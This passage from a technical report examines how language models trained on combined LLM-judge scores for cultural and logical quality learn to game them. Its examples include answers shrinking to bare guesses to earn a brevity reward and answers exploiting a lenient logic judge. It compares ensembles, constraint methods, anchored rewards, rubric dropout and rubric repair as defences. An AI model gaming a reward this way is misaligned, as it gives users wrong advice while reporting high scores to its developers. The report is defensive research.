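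The test can also miss rare failures. If none of 300 answers contains a particular fault, the fault's true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 10,000 faulty answers in a million.

Each new culture needs its own raters and its own run of at least the edits and best-of-N steps. Passing for German offices doesn't validate the score for Japanese ones, even with the same judges and combining rule, because the culture judge may work differently for each.

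The developer also has to test later models and draw new curves for them, even if the judges stay the same. The curves describe how a particular policy and a particular score behave together, and a new policy may often write answers that the old one almost never produced.

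## Reducing gaming and limiting what the score is used for

If a combined score fails under optimisation, the developer can make it harder to exploit or limit what it is used for. Researchers have tested several ways to do the first. These reduce the damage but do not eliminate it, and some need more than two judges or a long list of criteria.

### Several judges for each property

An ensemble combines the scores of several models that rate the same property. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. Yet two models with different pretraining runs chose a different best-of-16 answer more than half the time, so many of their errors were not shared, which is why combining their scores can help.

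On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries on 85.3 percent of prompts, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble of five reward models that shared their pretraining, and 90 percent for an ensemble of five models pretrained separately.

The ensembles still passed on errors that all their members made. When the researchers trained a chatbot on an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data. When they rewarded summaries for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Answer Z exploits the logic score in the same way.

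*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with n unbiased reward models, the loss from their errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, adding more of them only leads the policy more reliably to the answers the bias favours. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against several evaluators gave a smoother reward than training against one, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on school mathematics fell.

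A culture judge and a logic judge score different properties, so they are not an ensemble. The developer would need a separate panel of judges for each property. The panels would reduce random error, but if the logic judges only deduct marks for faults, they will all give Z full marks.

When a reward model is trained on pairs of answers, adding a constant to its scores for all answers to one prompt doesn't change how well it fits the pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this makes the median or minimum of several such models' scores meaningless unless training fixes the constant. A culture gate at 0.7 has the same problem if such a model supplies the score.

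### Stopping when a score is no longer informative

A developer can also stop rewarding a score once further increases no longer improve the answers. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the value where this happens the proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations using two scores, one for overlap with a reference reply and one for whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic text measures as a substitute for true quality.

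Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while bringing each score to its proxy point. During training, it raises the weight on a score that is below its proxy point and lowers the weight on a score that is above it. A weight can become negative, in which case the policy loses reward for raising that score further.

This method beat ordinary training with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, and it stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. But the limits had to be accurate. Quality levelled off early when they were 10 percent too low, and overoptimisation returned when they were 10 percent too high. Because the two scores were correlated, finding their limits together worked better than finding them separately.

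In the invented best-of-N results from the previous section, people's ratings of the logic keep improving until the logic judge's average reaches 0.94. But acceptance of the whole answer peaks when the logic judge's average is 0.89 and the culture judge's is 0.77. A developer who set the logic limit using only the logic ratings would set it too high.

The method works with two judges, but finding the limits requires repeated gold measurements. Because those measurements influence training, the developer needs a separate set of questions for the final test.

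### Giving one property priority

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for combining two rewards, including one adapted from the method of Moskovitz and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

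| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal mean | 13.8% | 22.0% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 20.2% | 21.3% |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2% | 21.9% |
| Adapted constraint method | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 45.3% | 58.1% |

Under the equal mean, answers shrank to an average of nine tokens, only enough for a bare guess. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes the same weakness in weighted sums. The model earns points for good behaviour whether or not its answer is correct, and those points are often easier to get than points for correctness.

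Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.1 didn't reliably help, because of how the training method, GRPO, uses rewards. For each answer, it subtracts the average reward for answers to the same prompt, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose that none of eight answers is correct and four are short. With a weight of 0.1, the short answers get 0.1 and the others get 0. After the subtraction and division, these rewards become +1 and −1, as they would with a weight of 0.5. Lowering the weight therefore has no effect when a problem is so hard that every answer is wrong.

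The minimum also failed, although it gives no reward for an answer that is short but wrong. A likely reason is that a full solution longer than 200 tokens received no reward, while a bare guess was occasionally both short and right. Ranking the four farewell answers sensibly doesn't guarantee that the minimum is safe to use in training.

The rule that worked gives one reward, the anchor, priority over the other. If a is the anchor's score and b the other score, the combined reward is

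a(1 + λb) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much the second score matters. For the farewell answers, let a be 1 if the culture score is at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise, let b be the logic score, and set λ to 1. Y then earns 0.85, W earns 0.75, and X and Z earn nothing.

To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues trained briefly on each reward alone and picked the one that changed the policy least. They reasoned that exploits usually involve answers the original model almost never writes. On mathematics, training on the easier reward moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness. For etiquette, the developer can choose cultural appropriateness as the anchor without this test, because good reasoning doesn't make up for wrong advice.

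But the anchor in these experiments was an exact check of the answer, and a culture judge is much less reliable. Making culture the anchor also rewards the policy more for exploiting that judge's errors. Li and colleagues leave open what to do when neither property deserves priority.

### Changing the criteria during or before training

At each training step, Rubric Dropout removes a random share of a checklist's criteria, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns reward only some of the time.

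Yang and colleagues tested this on the medical and science checklists described in the previous section. On science questions, dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent. On medical questions, the gain was 2.0 points. The best score reached during training hardly changed, so the method mainly helps when training continues past the peak. Dropping about 60 percent of the medical criteria made the result slightly worse than dropping none.

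The medical results for the 4-billion-parameter model are less certain than they look. The headline gain was 3.0 points, from 23.2 to 26.2 percent, but the researchers ran this setting twice, and the other run reached only 23.1 percent, about the same as no dropout. Nearly all the other settings had a single run. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger, but they also need repeating.

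Criteria that repeat each other weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5 percent of the time. A version called Block Dropout removes similar criteria as a group, which raises that chance to 50 percent. It improved the gold score further in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain was over the weaker of the two medical runs.

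Rubric Dropout always keeps at least three criteria, so it can't be applied directly to two scores. If it dropped the culture score for a step, X and Z would earn full marks in that step. A developer could still use it within a judge that has a long checklist. Even with three rewards, it did not prevent the collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the criteria before training starts. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For example, if a rubric requires only the capital of France, an answer that says Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for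 up to seven rounds.

Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics averaged 77.1 percent accuracy in identifying the better of two answers, compared with 74.0 percent for the best rival method and 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain didn't come from longer checklists. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an answer, average accuracy was 71.7 percent.

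The repaired rubrics also gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons, but this is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to grade the trained models and didn't track whether those grades fell while the training reward rose. The method also depends on the judge that confirms the defects, because the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

This approach works well with two judges because the developer can attack each rubric separately and then both at once. An attack on the logic rubric should soon produce something like Z, and the developer would then repair the rubric by requiring relevant claims. An attack on the culture rubric should produce something like X. A language model may not recognise that X's advice is wrong, so people from the reference group should confirm the defects in cultural advice.

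### Discounting scores that a second evaluator doesn't support

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, keep the original training score but reduce the influence of answers that a second evaluator rates much lower. In their medical experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored each answer with a checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored it without one. If D is the first score minus the second, the weight on the answer is

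w = exp(−2 · max(D/0.1 − 1.645, 0)).

An answer keeps its full weight until the first score exceeds the second by about 0.16. The weight falls to 0.49 at a difference of 0.2 and to 0.07 at 0.3. The method applies these weights before it calculates the group's average, because an overrated answer would otherwise raise the average and make the other answers look worse. If the second evaluator supports few of the answers to a prompt, the method also makes a smaller update for the whole group.

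Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no role in training, graded the results. It gave an average score of 0.317, compared with 0.271 for ordinary training. The gap between the training judge's score and Claude's fell from 0.294 to 0.232. The overclaim fraction fell from 24.6 to 22.0 percent, so more than a fifth of the criteria were still overclaimed. The training judge's score fell slightly, from 0.564 to 0.549, as one would expect if the policy had exploited the judge less.

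Tian and colleagues also prove that a test based on the difference between the two evaluators' scores can't detect an error that raises both scores by the same amount, because the difference stays the same. The second evaluator therefore has to make different mistakes from the first, which is hard to arrange because models make many of the same mistakes.

The logic judge can't serve as the second evaluator for the culture judge, because an answer can deserve very different scores for culture and logic. The developer needs another evaluator of culture. If this evaluator gave the four farewell answers the same scores as the invented panel, W, X and Y would keep their full weight, while Z, whose two culture scores would be 0.6 and 0.4, would get a weight of 0.49. Z would still score above the group's average under the equal mean, so training would still favour it, but about half as strongly.

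### One number or a pair

These methods leave open whether the developer should combine the two scores at all. People who prefer to report them separately argue that any sum hides a value judgement. A reader who sees only the total can't object to the trade-off in the weights. The person who sets the weights rarely has to face colleagues after following bad advice.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports eight separate scores because a single total could hide weak safety behind strong capabilities. In the invented best-of-N test, averaging the two gold measures also hid the drop in acceptance of the cultural advice.

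But many uses need a ranking, and a pair of scores often doesn't provide one. Among the four farewell answers, the pair rules out only X. If the developer doesn't publish a rule for combining the scores, the software or the reader will apply one anyway, perhaps by adding them, and nobody can test an unwritten rule. Training needs a rule too. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that several methods for training on multiple objectives still optimise one combination of them for each policy, so the same hacking can occur within each combination.

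Each argument holds for a different use of the score. Readers can weigh two numbers themselves, so reports rarely need a total. Selection and training need a rule for combining the numbers, and the objection that such a rule hides value judgements is a reason to state and justify it.

One compromise is to publish the component scores with the combined score. *ReasModel* (2026), a system for mathematical modelling, reports three component scores alongside a weighted total. It gives the largest weight, 0.50, to meeting the requirements of the problem, because good writing shouldn't make up for a missing analysis.

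Another compromise is to report both scores but use a culture gate to choose answers. Setting the gate's threshold is still a value judgement, but people from the reference group can discuss it. They can look at answers near the threshold and say whether they would accept them, which is easier than choosing a weight.

The developer can also calculate the ranking for a range of weights and report how often it changes. Suppose any culture weight from 0.5 to 0.7 seems defensible for the farewell answers. Z ranks first in the first half of that range, Y in the next third and W in the last sixth. Z's first place under the equal mean therefore depends heavily on the weight.

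With a weighted mean, this calculation takes little compute because the developer only has to compare the rankings at the two ends of the weight range. Each answer's total changes linearly with the weight, so an answer that scores higher than another at both ends also scores higher everywhere in between. The same holds for two models' average scores.

A ranking can be wrong even if it stays the same when the weights change. Z wins at every culture weight from 0.3 to 0.5, although only 40 percent of the invented panel accept its advice. Multiplying each logic score by coverage helps more than adjusting the weights, because Y then wins at any culture weight between about 0.38 and 0.67, instead of only between 0.60 and 0.67.

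### What each use requires

The table below lists suggested requirements for each use. Each column adds to the one before it, because pressure on the score increases from reporting to selection to training.

| | Reporting | Selecting | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the score | A pair; a total only with its weights and reasons | A written rule, with both scores kept on record | A written rule that gives one property priority or limits each score |
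| Evidence required | Agreement with a panel for each culture, edit tests for each judge, and a check that the judges measure different things | Also a best-of-N test with human ratings, up to four times the planned N | Also a training run with human checks throughout, and a test with a planted bias |
| Who signs off on the reference group | Members of the group who didn't write the rubric | Also the person responsible for the product's users in that culture | The same people, who sign again after reading the trained policy's answers |
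| What triggers a retest | A new judge model, prompt, rubric or culture, or a change in customs | Also a new answering model, a larger N or a new combining rule | Also a longer run, a new training method, or a gold score that falls while the combined score rises |
| When to refuse to combine | The ranking changes within the range of defensible weights | People accept the chosen answers no more often than random ones, or acceptance falls as N grows | The gold score falls within the planned length of training, or the culture judge often passes polite but wrong advice |

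The developer shouldn't be the only one to approve the reference group, because that choice determines whose disagreement counts as an error. For the farewell question, someone has to decide whether the group includes people who moved to Germany last year and whether it covers small family firms as well as large companies. The people who approve the group should be able to block the use of the score.

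The four farewell answers have an average culture score of 0.65 and an average logic score of 0.80. The developer should publish these two averages and the average coverage of 0.75, but leave out the total because different defensible weights produce different winners. Four answers are far too few for a real report, but the same reasoning applies to thousands.

The equal mean fails for selection. It picks Z, and in the invented best-of-N test, acceptance fell by more than the developer's plan allowed. A culture gate at 0.7, followed by ranking on logic multiplied by coverage, picks Y instead. This is a new rule, so it needs its own best-of-N test before anyone uses it. If the candidates include only X and Z, the gate rejects both, and the system should pass the question to a person instead of lowering the threshold.

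Training on the new rule would still be unsafe, because a politer version of X could pass the gate. With a culture score of 0.7, that version would earn the maximum reward of 1.0 under the anchored rule with λ = 1, more than Y's 0.85. The developer should not train on the score until the culture judge reliably marks down polite answers that recommend the wrong act.
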